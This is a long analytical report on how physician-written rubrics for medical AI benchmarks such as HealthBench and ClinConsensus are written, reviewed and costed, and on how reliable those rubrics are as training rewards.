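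Criteria about seeking medical care had a similar effect. Agnoli and colleagues found that the summaries earned 52% of the points on high-risk questions, 43% on medium-risk questions and 27% on low-risk questions. When they removed the shared criterion on emergency referrals and every specific accuracy or completeness criterion about seeking care, the high-risk score fell to 36%, the medium-risk score to 41% and the low-risk score to 23%. Most of the advantage on high-risk questions had come from telling people to see a doctor or call an ambulance.

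Google's summaries referred users appropriately in 95% of the emergency conversations. If a model in training did as well, its answers would seldom differ on that criterion, so training on it would improve the model little. A developer might still keep the criterion to stop the model from getting worse.

The study also directly compares a general check with specific ones. Of the summaries whose rubric required "no factually incorrect information", 93% met that criterion. But 28% of those that met it contained an inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that a physician had named in a specific criterion. One such claim was that blood tests every two weeks were enough for a drug that could become toxic within days. The same grader applied both kinds of criteria, so it apparently detected many false claims only when a criterion described them. A physician in the Japanese review had objected that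 a nearly identical general criterion was impossible to judge, but the research team kept it.

These results are weak evidence of how many criteria are faulty. Agnoli and colleagues report no review of the criteria, and no physician checked GPT-4.1's marks on the summaries. The sample was large but limited to English questions about health problems, and the summaries averaged only 283 words. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the summaries lost. Some of that content may have been unnecessary detail that the criteria required, and the scores can't separate those cases from real omissions.

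### The case for individual authors

These audits are less damaging to criteria written by individual physicians than they may seem. Hisada and colleagues count only about 20 medical corrections among the general improvements to their 1,022 criteria. Many of the other faults they describe are wrong plus or minus signs, duplicates or unfinished sentences, which are weak evidence of poor medical judgement by the physicians.

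A panel would not necessarily have detected more of the planted errors either. Panellists could all agree that each of the four warfarin criteria was correct and still overlook the missing dose limit, because rating a list is different from looking for gaps in it. None of the three studies compared a single author's criteria with panel-approved versions for the same conversations, so the benefit of a panel remains unknown.

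Different authors' mistakes may also partly cancel out over a large training set, although shared habits, such as rewarding too much detail, would not.

A second reading also takes little physician time compared with a panel. The plan for the Japanese review allowed about 40 physician-hours for two reviewers to check 80 conversations, or roughly 2.4 physician-minutes per criterion, including the time to grade an answer. A language model could check for mistakes first. The one that drafted the Japanese criteria flagged five cases for human review, three of which involved faults in the original or the translation. But only the physicians caught criteria that were clinically redundant or overly specific.

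## ClinConsensus: the reported cost of 75,000 criterion instances

The Japanese reviewers worked on criteria that other physicians had already written. Zheng and colleagues report what it took to write a large set from scratch. For ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark they built at the technology company Alibaba, 141 physicians produced 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, for a total of 75,000 criterion instances, more than HealthBench has. Other physicians then answered a sample of the cases, and their answers met only a third of the criteria.

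### A general list behind each rubric

The physicians either invented each case or adapted it from a real patient's record after removing identifying details. Each case has a reference answer. About 60% of the cases are for health professionals, and the rest are for patients, relatives and other lay users. The criteria have no point values, so an answer loses as much for omitting diet advice as for omitting an emergency warning.

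Zheng and colleagues worked from a bank of 73 general criteria, which they call "consensus-level". They based it on existing evaluation metrics, interviews with experts and published research. This is a looser basis than a Delphi survey with a fixed threshold, so "consensus-level" does not mean that a panel voted on each item.

Physicians use the bank as a guide rather than a checklist. Some items cannot be marked on a single answer, such as whether a system is equally accurate in several languages or lets users give feedback. Others conflict in practice. One requires complete information about risks and coping strategies and another rules out redundant content, so the physician writing the criteria has to decide how much this patient needs.

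One case concerns a 62-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure who has had chest tightness on exertion, followed by chest pain and sweating at night. Guidelines treat this as a possible heart attack and call for an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The rubric therefore requires urgent language, suitable tests and questions about missing vital signs. It also requires drug and non-drug treatments, follow-up advice and a traceable source such as a Chinese guideline, all of which closely follow items in the bank.

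About 42% of the criteria are unique to one case. If that is a share of all 75,000 instances, about 31,500 have their own wording and about 43,500 use wording that also appears in at least one other case, which is a much larger shared portion than in HealthBench.

### Three workstreams with different depths of review

Zheng and colleagues divided the work among three groups of physicians. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that each group had the same mix of easy and hard cases.

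| | Workstream A | Workstream B | Workstream C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | about 1,800 | 200 | about 500 |
| Physicians | 100 authors, 19 senior reviewers | 12 authors | 7 authors, 3 reviewers |
| Review | Cross-review within the specialty, plus in-depth audits of 10–30% of cases | One quality check of every case, repeated if it finds problems | Format check of every case, content check of about 80% |
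| Cases per author | 18 | 17 | 71 |
| Writing hours per author | about 210 | about 200 | about 850 |

A physician other than the author reviewed every case, and workstreams A and B dropped cases that still had problems after three rounds of revision. In workstream A, the share of cases that reviewers audited depended on the quality of the author's earlier work. This saves senior physicians' time, but a 10% audit of 18 cases covers only about two. If a fifth of an author's cases had faults, the author would still have a 64% chance of passing an audit of two.

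Each author in workstream C wrote more than 2,000 criteria over the equivalent of about five months of full-time work, while HealthBench's physicians averaged 188 conversation-specific criteria. One author's habit, such as always demanding lifestyle advice, would therefore affect far more of the data in workstream C, so its more extensive content review makes sense. An outside physician could test whether the extra review worked by rereading 50 cases from each workstream and counting the faults.

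### Half an hour and RMB 21 per criterion instance

Writing a case took roughly 8, 12 or 16 physician-hours, depending on its difficulty, and independent review took another 2 to 4.

| Work | Cases | Hours per case | Physician-hours | Minutes per criterion instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, low difficulty | 900 | 8 | 7,200 | 16 |
| Writing, medium difficulty | 800 | 12 | 9,600 | 24 |
| Writing, high difficulty | 800 | 16 | 12,800 | 32 |
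| Review | 2,500 | 2–4 | 5,000–10,000 | 4–8 |
| Total | 2,500 | 14–16 on average | 34,600–39,600 | 28–32 |

Writing therefore took 29,600 hours, and writing and review together took about half an hour per criterion instance. Zheng and colleagues put the cost of building the data at about RMB 1.6 million (roughly $224,000). That is RMB 640 per case and RMB 21 (about $3) per criterion instance.

Half an hour is longer than the 10 to 18 physician-minutes that a RAND/UCLA panel spends on each indication, but it includes writing the case and the reference answer. If the rubric took half of the authors' time, each criterion took about 12 minutes to write, and if it took a quarter, about six. A developer who already has questions from real users would mainly be paying for the rubric writing.

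The review hours may be too high. Workstream A audited only 10% to 30% of its cases in depth, and cross-reviewing each of the others might have taken much less than two hours. If the 2 to 4 hours applied only to cases that had an in-depth or content review, the total would fall only slightly, to 25 to 27 minutes per criterion instance, because writing accounts for most of the labour.

Filtering out easy cases could raise the total. Physicians graded answers from three models, DeepSeek V3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed any case on which the combined score was 50% or higher. Grading one answer from each model for 2,500 cases takes 225,000 marks, or 3,750 hours at one minute per mark. The removed cases also took time to write. If producing 2,500 cases meant writing 3,000, the writing took a fifth longer than the table shows.

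The hours and the money are also hard to reconcile, because together they imply that physicians earned RMB 40 to 46 an hour. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Average Annual Wages of Employees in Urban Units in 2025*, professional and technical staff at larger enterprises earned an average of RMB 155,491 a year, or about RMB 78 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. Wang's *DeepSeek job ads call for interns to label medical data* reports that the AI company advertised RMB 500 a day for interns with medical backgrounds, or about RMB 63 an hour for an eight-hour day. Attending physicians at major hospitals would be unlikely to accept less than interns.

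Either the physicians worked fewer hours than the estimate or the work cost more than RMB 1.6 million. At RMB 78 an hour, the reported budget would buy about 20,500 hours, or 16 minutes per criterion instance. If the reported hours are right, each criterion instance cost RMB 36 to 41 at the same rate. Zheng and colleagues call the budget an order-of-magnitude figure because the contract terms are confidential, so an error of this size would not be surprising.

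For a developer in another country, the hours are more useful than the reported cost. Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026), an advertisement for remote work, offers up to $120 an hour. At that rate, the ClinConsensus hours would cost $4.2 million to $4.8 million, or $55 to $63 per criterion instance, about 20 times the reported amount. Few projects would pay every physician a radiologist's top rate, but the country where a project hires physicians could easily affect its budget more than the review method it chooses.

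### Physicians who answered the cases met 34% of the criteria

Zheng and colleagues chose 285 cases at random to find out how many criteria a physician's answer would normally meet. Physicians wrote answers, and an independent group of physicians marked them against the rubrics. The answers met 2,904 of 8,550 criteria, or 34%. On average, an answer met 10.19 of its 30 criteria. The median was 9, and the middle half of the answers met between 6 and 14.

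Zheng and colleagues turned this average into a threshold for the benchmark's main score. An answer that meets $s$ of the 30 criteria earns

$$c = \frac{\max(0,\; s-9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets nine criteria or fewer scores zero. Meeting ten criteria scores 4.8%, fifteen scores 28.6% and all thirty scores 100%. This is meant to avoid rewarding answers that meet a few easy criteria but omit essential advice. However, the physicians' own answers met a median of nine criteria, so at least half of them would score zero.

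The threshold would be a poor training reward because a model would learn nothing from a prompt on which all its answers met nine criteria or fewer. Using the share of criteria met as the reward would avoid this problem.

Models met more of the criteria than the physicians did. Two separate groups of physicians marked 11 models' answers to 250 cases and judged that the answers met 51% and 54% of the criteria, or about 15 to 16 out of 30. These are the right figures to compare with the physicians' 34%, because physicians did the marking in both experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the benchmark's main grader, marked only 37% of the same criteria as met.

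The two groups agreed fairly well, with an average macro F1 of 0.77 across the models, compared with 0.67 between HealthBench's physicians. The higher agreement fits the earlier evidence on case-specific criteria, although ClinConsensus also had secondary checkers.

### Why the physicians' scores were so low

The rubrics may require more than a good answer needs. Every case has exactly 30 criteria, however simple the question, so an author who has listed 20 important points must find 10 more. In the chest pain case, a physician might tell the man to call an ambulance immediately because he could be having a heart attack. That is the most important advice, but it meets few of the criteria on treatment options, follow-up and sources.

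Removing the easy cases probably made this worse. Models can score low on a case because the medicine is hard, or because the rubric contains many points that good answers reasonably leave out. Removing the cases on which models scored well leaves a higher proportion of both kinds. A developer who selects training prompts this way should therefore check the rubrics with the lowest scores before assuming that the models are at fault.

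Some criteria may also reflect the author's personal preferences. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese online consultations, had a language model draft each rubric from one physician's reply. Other physicians then revised or removed criteria that were too specific to that reply. A conventional review might miss such criteria, because people readily approve reasonable criteria they would never have thought to include. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers finance and law, experts agreed with one another 93.9% of the time on whether criteria were valid. But preferences cannot account for most of the ClinConsensus criteria, since models met about half of them without seeing the rubrics.

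Brevity is most likely the main cause. In *WHBench* (2026), a women's health benchmark, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers ran from 200 to 500. A 94-word answer has about three words for each of 30 criteria. Short replies are also normal in Chinese online medicine. JD Health, the platform behind *MedRealMM*, strictly limits the length of each reply, so the benchmark's rubrics also include a length limit.

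The evidence from ClinConsensus itself is less clear. Among the models' answers, length had almost no correlation with the share of criteria met (0.04). Its correlation with the thresholded score was 0.21 after Zheng and colleagues adjusted for the model and the case. Models usually write long answers, so these correlations may not apply to answers as short as a physician's.

Short answers also leave more for the marker to infer. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness and had nearly fainted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview but left several instructions general or implicit, and the two groups of physicians disagreed widely about which criteria it met (macro F1 of 0.25). They agreed closely on a more explicit answer to the same case from xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast (0.92). A physician who writes "go to the emergency department now" may think it obvious that the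 patient shouldn't change any medication first, but a strict marker would give no credit for advice left unstated.

Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the gap of 17 to 20 points between physicians and models. The 135 physicians who wrote or marked answers included 80 residents, who are still training in their specialty, but Zheng and colleagues describe those who wrote the answers as attending physicians from top-tier hospitals. All 80 residents were in a group of 90 that marked the models' answers. The other group of markers had 45 members and no residents, yet the two groups' shares of criteria marked as met differed by only three percentage points. Junior markers are therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Inexperience could explain more of it if residents did write many of the answers.

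### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could test these explanations on 60 of the cases, which have 1,800 criteria in total. Two attending physicians and two residents would answer each case as they normally would, then add anything missing that a thorough reply needs. Three other physicians would vote on each criterion without seeing the answers. *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, uses a similar vote, in which three experts independently choose "keep" or "delete" and a criterion stays if at least two choose "keep".

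The voters should decide whether a good answer needs the point. Expert ratings collected by Zhu and colleagues showed that asking only whether a point is medically valid would remove very few points.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Physicians write short answers | Scores rise sharply when physicians expand their answers |
| Criteria reflect authors' preferences | Voters delete many criteria, and the original answers score much higher on the rest |
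| Rubrics are demanding | Voters keep most criteria, but even the expanded answers miss many |
| The sample was too junior | Attending physicians score well above residents on the same cases |

More than one explanation could be right. If brevity is the main cause, the criteria may be medically sound, but training on them would favour long answers unless the developer added a length limit like the one in *MedRealMM*. If preferences are the main cause, the developer would need to delete the unnecessary criteria, because a length limit would not help.

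The experiment would take about 245 physician-hours, at 20 minutes for each pair of answers and 30 seconds for each vote or mark. That is less than 1% of the time spent on ClinConsensus.

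## Benchmarks in which two or more physicians check each rubric

Some benchmarks have a second or third physician check every rubric before anyone uses it. These physicians review the rubric one after another or vote once, without the repeated rounds of a Delphi survey, so this level of review falls between a single author and a formal panel.

OpenAI had more than one physician check each rubric in HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models answer health professionals, released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, the company uses this benchmark and the original HealthBench, both with rubrics written by physicians, to measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and timely referral. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), an independent summary of OpenAI's paper, describes how each example was made. One physician held a conversation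 with ChatGPT, wrote the rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7. A second physician independently reviewed the example's realism and difficulty and the quality of the rubric. A third resolved ambiguities and confirmed that the content was clinically accurate and relevant. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail (red teaming).

The project involved 190 physicians and 15,079 candidate examples, of which OpenAI kept 525. OpenMFM reports no hours, and any estimate depends heavily on whether the discarded candidates are counted. Suppose each candidate took one physician-hour across the three phases. The final examples would then account for 525 hours, or 28 minutes for each of their 1,135 criteria, which is close to the figure for ClinConsensus. If all 15,079 candidates went through every phase, the total would be about 15,000 hours, or 13 hours per surviving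 criterion. OpenAI's selection favoured difficult examples, so a developer building a training set could keep many of the candidates that OpenAI discarded, and the time per criterion would be closer to the lower figure.

The rubrics average two criteria per example, compared with 11 in HealthBench and 30 in ClinConsensus. One wrong criterion could distort half of a two-criterion rubric but only a thirtieth of a ClinConsensus rubric, so careful review of each criterion matters more for the shorter rubrics.

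Three physicians had approved the rubrics, but other physicians still found them hard to satisfy. Specialists in the relevant field, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI, scored 42.7 out of 100 on clinical consultations, 32.1 on writing and documentation, and 56.3 on medical research. Because each example has so few criteria, the brevity of physicians' answers explains these scores less well than it did for ClinConsensus. As in ClinConsensus, selecting difficult examples may also have favoured rubrics with unreasonable demands. OpenAI subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 to discourage padding.

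### Checking the criteria against guidelines

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) compared all 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines and similar documents. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, excluded the non-clinical criteria and searched for a guideline passage to support each of the others. Kaul and Khurshid verified all the exclusions and inspected the matches.

| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
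|---|---|---|
| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline does not cover it | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical (formatting, asking for context) | 150 | – |

Kaul and Khurshid subtract three percentage points to allow for errors in the matching, which puts the supported share at 86%. Three points is about 30 criteria, slightly more than the 28 contradictions. The supported share is therefore fairly reliable, but the true number of contradictions could be much higher or lower.

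One of Kaul and Khurshid's own experiments suggests how a model could report a contradiction that does not exist. They described a real patient whose pancreatitis had stopped after treatment with ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. They gave Gemini models the drug's official label, which does not list pancreatitis among its uses, and the models wrongly confirmed that the drug would be ineffective. The models had treated the omission as evidence against the drug, and they answered correctly once they also had the published case report. If Gemini 3 Flash made the same mistake with guidelines, some of the 28 criteria counted as contradicted belong with the 67 that the guidelines do not cover.

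Even a criterion that does contradict a guideline may be correct. Guidelines set general standards that are simple enough for people to follow, and committees update them slowly. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. The swelling was a side effect of diltiazem, and the furosemide she took to reduce it worsened her low potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and both the swelling and the heart condition improved. OpenEvidence, a service that draws on guidelines, recommended more furosemide for the same case. A criterion that required a lower dose of furosemide would suit this patient but might count as contradicting the guideline, while one that required a higher dose might pass the check.

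Guideline support is therefore good evidence that a criterion reflects accepted medical practice, but weaker evidence that it fits the patient. Two specialists, each spending five minutes per criterion, could find out which of the 28 contradicted criteria were mistakes in less than five hours of combined time.

Kaul and Khurshid are more concerned about the 86%. In large studies, only about 55% to 60% of the care patients received followed guidelines, so they suspect that physicians who write rubrics defer to documents instead of drawing on their own experience. But the two percentages measure different things. A physician may know the recommended treatment and fail to deliver it because the clinic is busy or the patient refuses. A rubric describes what a good answer should contain, so it is likely to follow guidelines more closely than daily practice does.

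A developer can best use the check to decide which criteria physicians should read. Two specialists who spent five minutes each on every one of the 1,135 criteria would need 189 hours in total. They would need 17 hours if they read only the 104 clinical criteria without guideline support, but they would miss criteria that a guideline supports and the patient does not need. They would also skip the 150 non-clinical criteria, some of which concern asking the user for more information, the subject HealthBench's physicians disagreed about most.

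### Four cheaper arrangements

Other developers have checked rubrics with far fewer physicians.

| Arrangement | Who drafts the criteria | Physicians or other clinical experts per criterion | Prompts or cases | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-or-delete vote | Language models | 3 | 5,200 | over 60,000 |
| Two independent authors, then a third physician | Two physicians | 3 | 282 | 3,130 |
| One peer reviewer, with disputed marks returned | One clinician | 2 | 5 | 184 |
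| Adjudication of disputed criteria only | One specialist | 2, or more in a dispute | 1,536 | 6,411 |

None of the four studies reports the hours worked or the share of criteria that reviewers changed or dropped, so only their designs can be compared.

The keep-or-delete vote comes from *MedDialogRubrics*, a benchmark by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group. Each criterion is something a doctor should ask during a consultation, such as whether chest pain spreads to the left arm. A language model drafts several sets of criteria for each case from a store of guideline facts. Another model scores the drafts, and a further check confirms that they cover the warning signs. Three clinical experts then vote independently on each criterion and write comments. The team keeps criteria with at least two "keep" votes, merges duplicates and revises the wording based on the comments. If each vote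 took 30 seconds, 60,000 kept criteria would take 1,500 expert-hours, or 1.5 minutes each, plus the time spent on deleted criteria.

A majority vote is good at removing obvious faults and poor at removing plausible padding. If each expert independently votes to keep a criterion with probability $p$, the chance that it survives is

$$P(\text{kept}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

The first term adds the probabilities that each of the three pairs of experts votes "keep", and the second corrects for counting a unanimous vote three times. A clearly wrong criterion that each expert would keep 20% of the time survives 10% of votes. But a true, unnecessary criterion that each expert would keep 70% of the time survives 78% of votes, so three voters remove fewer of these than one voter. The instructions matter more than the number of voters, because asking whether a good answer needs the point lowers $p$ for unnecessary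 criteria.

The experts in this arrangement also judge a list that somebody else wrote, so they may not notice what it omits. Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) reduced that risk in *PanCanBench* by having two oncology fellows, who are physicians training as cancer specialists, write separate rubrics for each question. The questions came from patients and relatives who had contacted a pancreatic cancer charity. Language models then tested and merged the two rubrics, and a third fellow decided which criteria to keep and how many points each was worth.

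In a published example on treating pancreatic cancer, both fellows wanted the answer to cover the cancer's stage, surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. One also required the names of the main chemotherapy regimens, and the other required a statement that treatment depends on the tumour's location. One gave each of the four shared criteria 10 points, while the other gave them 5, 3, 3 and 2, so radiation made up 25% of the points for these criteria in one rubric and 15% in the other. With a single author, that person's omissions and weights would have entered the benchmark unchecked.

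The tests between writing and merging took no physician time. Two models graded the same answers with each fellow's rubric, and if their scores differed by more than 20 points out of 100, another model rewrote the unclear criteria. One criterion was just the statement that high-dose vitamin C has no proven benefit against any cancer. One grader gave an answer all 10 points because it did not support the treatment, and the other gave the same answer none because it did not mention the weak evidence. The new wording requires the answer to "explicitly state" that the benefit is unproven. A physician could easily approve the original wording without noticing the ambiguity, because the statement is true.

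Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, also compared graders, but to check a clinician's marks. A clinician writes a difficult case and an ideal answer, which supplies the criteria and their weights. A second clinician reviews the rubric for questionable medicine, wrong weights and missing criteria. Three models then answer the case, and a clinician and the same three models mark the answers. If at least two of the models disagree with one of the clinician's marks, the clinician reviews it and makes the final decision.

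This second look takes little time. The models disagreed with 40, 35 and 30 of the clinicians' 552 marks, or 105 times in total. Since a mark goes back only if two models dispute it, at most 52 marks could have gone back. At two minutes each, the clinicians would have needed less than two hours. If Ismail and colleagues counted the disagreements only after the clinicians had changed some marks, the original number was higher. The procedure also leaves a clinician's error in place when the models make the same error.

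Ismail and colleagues describe the peer review as turning one expert's opinion into "specialty consensus", which is a strong term for two people. In their obstetric case, a woman pregnant with twins has severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The rubric treats asthma as a relative contraindication to the drug labetalol, meaning that the benefits may still justify using it. All three models called the drug contraindicated without that qualification and lost the points, even though its US label also lists asthma as a contraindication. The clinicians may well be right, but a larger panel might disagree on this question. The models met only 7% to 12% of this rubric by weight. The study kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%, so its selection, like that of ClinConsensus, could favour rubrics with debatable criteria.

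For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists wrote the criteria and attached a source to each medical claim. An AI system compared the criteria with about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. It classed each criterion as verified, as lacking evidence, or as relying on evidence that did not apply to the case. Three physicians used its reports to check the evidence, and the specialists revised and resubmitted criteria until they passed. Two independent reviewers dealt only with disputes, such as conflicts between guidelines.

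If each criterion went to one of the three evidence checkers and took a minute, the checkers spent about 107 hours in total, or 36 each. They also checked more than Kaul and Khurshid did on HealthBench Professional, because the guideline passage had to apply to a patient of that age, with that condition and that type of test.

Even well-sourced criteria can require something the user did not request. In cases built from real laboratory reports, models earned 37% of the points for applying evidence to the patient but only 17% for criteria that required them to state the relevant rule and name a source, most often a Chinese guideline. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the report. Zhao, Yang and colleagues defend these criteria on the grounds that a named source lets a clinician verify the advice. But training on them would teach a model to cite guidelines whether or not the user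 wanted them, and checking the criteria against the evidence would not reveal this fault.

### What the second and third physician add

The few studies that count reviewers' decisions seem to conflict. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), a benchmark of the values behind medical decisions, one physician could approve, edit or reject each model-written case. A second physician, who did not know what the first had done, then approved or rejected the remaining cases. Physicians rejected 60 of 110 cases (55%) across the two reviews and revised the labels for the values at stake in 18 of the 50 they kept. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found that at least one of two reviewers objected to only 6.4% of criteria.

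Much of this difference may come from the unit of review. The Japanese rubrics had about 13 criteria each. If objections fell at random, the chance that a rubric would draw at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.064)^{13} \approx 0.58$$

By this estimate, 58% of rubrics would have had at least one disputed criterion, close to the 55% of cases that the physicians rejected. The true figure is probably lower because faults tend to cluster in the same rubrics, and objecting to one criterion is much milder than rejecting a case. Still, many rubrics can contain a fault even when reviewers change only a few per cent of criteria.

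Neither study shows how many faults the second reviewer found that the first had missed. If two people review the same criteria separately, developers can count these faults and estimate how many both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found two-thirds of the second reviewer's faults, so 40 is probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 60. Together they found 50, which leaves about 10. The second reviewer found about half of the 60, so an equally thorough third reviewer would find about five of those 10. The number of new faults therefore falls quickly with each reviewer, from 40 to 10 to about five. This method understates the total if some faults are hard for everyone to see, and it does not work if the second reviewer has seen the first one's notes.

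More reviewers do not necessarily make criteria easier to mark, either. When two fellows graded answers with 424 of the *PanCanBench* criteria, their kappa was 0.52, close to the 0.51 in the Japanese study. In the evidence-traceable benchmark, three senior physicians had an average kappa of 0.81, although fewer physicians had checked most of its criteria. Some of that difference comes from comparing each physician with the joint verdict of the other two rather than with one colleague. The benchmark's criteria had also been split into the smallest units that a grader could mark.

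A third physician does not remove the need for a separate fact-check either. In *PanCanBench*, OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of 22 models (82.3%) but made factual errors more often than the company's other models. The fellows could not list every false claim an answer might contain. Zhao, Damle and colleagues therefore had two models with web access check each claim separately, and counted an error only when both labeled the claim false.

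Physicians can also agree on something false, and comparing their opinions will not reveal the error. Kaul and Khurshid illustrate this with 5,105 answers that two physicians and GPT-4.1 marked for factual accuracy in the original HealthBench. The pattern of agreement would be the same whether GPT-4.1 had been right every time or only 66% of the time.

Neither HealthBench Professional's published results nor the four cheaper projects compare a single author's rubric with the reviewed version of the same rubric, which would settle the value of extra physicians. The closest is an experiment in *PanCanBench* in which GPT-5 wrote rubrics from the same instructions and sample answers that the fellows used. Average scores were 17.9 points higher with GPT-5's rubrics than with the fellows', and the best model reached 95.2%, while the ranking of the models hardly changed. Such lenient rubrics would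 give a strong model little to learn from, because many of its answers would tie near full marks. But the experiment compares physicians with a model, and one fellow working alone might have written rubrics as demanding as those of three.

*EvidenceAgentBench* may provide a direct comparison of rubrics before and after physician review. One author drafted the current rubrics, and physicians are now reviewing them. The author plans to publish how many criteria the physicians keep, edit and delete, along with new scores for the same models.

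Other teams could make the comparison without recruiting anyone. Zhao, Damle and colleagues had two complete rubrics for every question before they merged them, and Hisada and colleagues have released the text of every criterion at each stage of review. A model could grade the same answers with the early and final versions of each rubric, which would show how many answers change rank after a second or third physician checks the rubric.

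## How many criteria training runs use, and who or what writes them

Regrading answers in this way would show whether a second or third physician changes a model's score, but only training on the criteria would show whether the added physicians change what a model learns. Published training runs use from about 2,400 to well over 100,000 criteria, and language models wrote or drafted the largest sets.

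### The size of published runs

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 155,000 criteria for 20,166 medical prompts (including some for validation), using a reference answer for each. A small model trained with these rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than one trained on a grader's overall mark from 1 to 10.

Later medical runs used fewer prompts. For ConRub-Med, Zhu and colleagues combined criteria proposed by three language models. In *ClinAlign* (2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues had physicians revise criteria that GPT-5.1 drafted for 7,034 health questions. *MetaRubric* (2026) includes a dental set of 980 examples. Other developers have trained on HealthBench's physician-written criteria. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations, which would have about 46,000 criterion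 instances at the benchmark's average.

Two well-documented non-medical runs used expert criteria to train models to follow detailed instructions. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports one, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports the other.

| Run | Medical? | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | Criterion instances | Who or what wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
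| Gunjal and colleagues | Yes | 20,166 | 7–8 | 155,000 | One language model |
| Lyu and colleagues | Yes | 7,034 | 7–20 | 49,000–141,000 | One language model, then physicians |
| Zhu and colleagues | 90% of prompts | 5,166 | 11.5 | 59,378 | Three language models |
| *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* | Yes | 4,000 | about 11 | 46,000 | Physicians |
| Mehta and colleagues | No | about 900 | 10–40 | about 18,000 | Experts, with a second expert's review |
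| *MetaRubric*, dental set | Yes | 980 | 8.8 | 8,672 | Language models |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | No | 321 | 7.4 | 2,400 | Experts |

The smallest run shows how cheap grading is compared with writing criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch took 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a test of instruction following, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 80% of the prompts and kept 81 for validation. Over 50 training steps, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made roughly 95,000 marks for about $12. At the cost per criterion reported for ClinConsensus, $12 would pay for four criteria.

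The average score on the 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but some of the gain may be luck, because Rao and Callison-Burch saved ten versions of the model during training and chose the one that did best on those same prompts. When they generated new answers and had a different model grade them, the gain was only 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Can a few careful rubrics replace many?

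Mehta and colleagues got a much clearer gain from about 900 prompts. Their experts wrote tasks such as scheduling and business correspondence, with a median of 19 criteria per task. A second expert reviewed each prompt and rubric, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

The researchers also tested every criterion on a model grader. They marked a reference answer by hand and checked that the grader gave the same mark. Then they edited the answer so that the correct mark changed, and checked that the grader's mark changed too. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration until the criterion's author defined the term more precisely. The same test could improve medical criteria, since physicians often endorse a criterion and then disagree about whether an answer meets it.

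After training, a 4-billion-parameter model met 73.4% of the criteria on new prompts, up from 57.9%. A model about 60 times larger met 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved by 8.4 and 10.1 percentage points on two tests that other teams designed. These results come from a single training run, and all four researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data.

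The experiment doesn't test whether a few careful rubrics can replace many, because it doesn't compare them with a larger set or with cheaper rubrics for the same prompts. Mehta and colleagues note that another team gained only 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with model-written rubrics, but that team used a different model and training method. The set also isn't especially small, since 900 prompts with about 20 criteria each need about 18,000 criteria.

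A small set of criteria is also more likely to be enough to teach a model to follow instructions than to teach it medicine. Mehta and colleagues suggest that their model learned one general skill, keeping track of many requirements. That would explain why training on single messages improved its performance in longer conversations. Medical knowledge is less transferable. For example, learning not to recommend ibuprofen with warfarin teaches a model little about rashes in children.

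The medical evidence supports training on more questions. Lyu and colleagues trained a model on sets of 1,000 to 20,000 questions, using the same total computing for each set, so the model saw questions in the smaller sets more often. Scores on HealthBench-Hard, the benchmark's most difficult subset, rose with every increase in the number of questions, with the largest gains between 1,000 and 5,000.

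Better criteria and scoring may partly make up for having fewer prompts, though. Zhu and colleagues' model scored 39.0 on HealthBench-Hard after training on 5,166 prompts. They cite scores for InfiMed-ORBIT, another medical training method, of 33.6 with 8,000 prompts and 37.3 with 28,000. The two methods differ in too many ways to show how much of the higher score came from the criteria.

### Where the 27-point gap comes from

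Mehta and colleagues support the case for expert authors by citing a gap of roughly 27 percentage points in accuracy between human-written and model-written rubrics. The figure comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which didn't train any models on the rubrics. The researchers collected 1,147 pairs of answers to general prompts and had models choose the answer that people preferred. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 57.8% of the time with its own rubrics and 84.9% with human ones. Across the seven models in this comparison, the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points.

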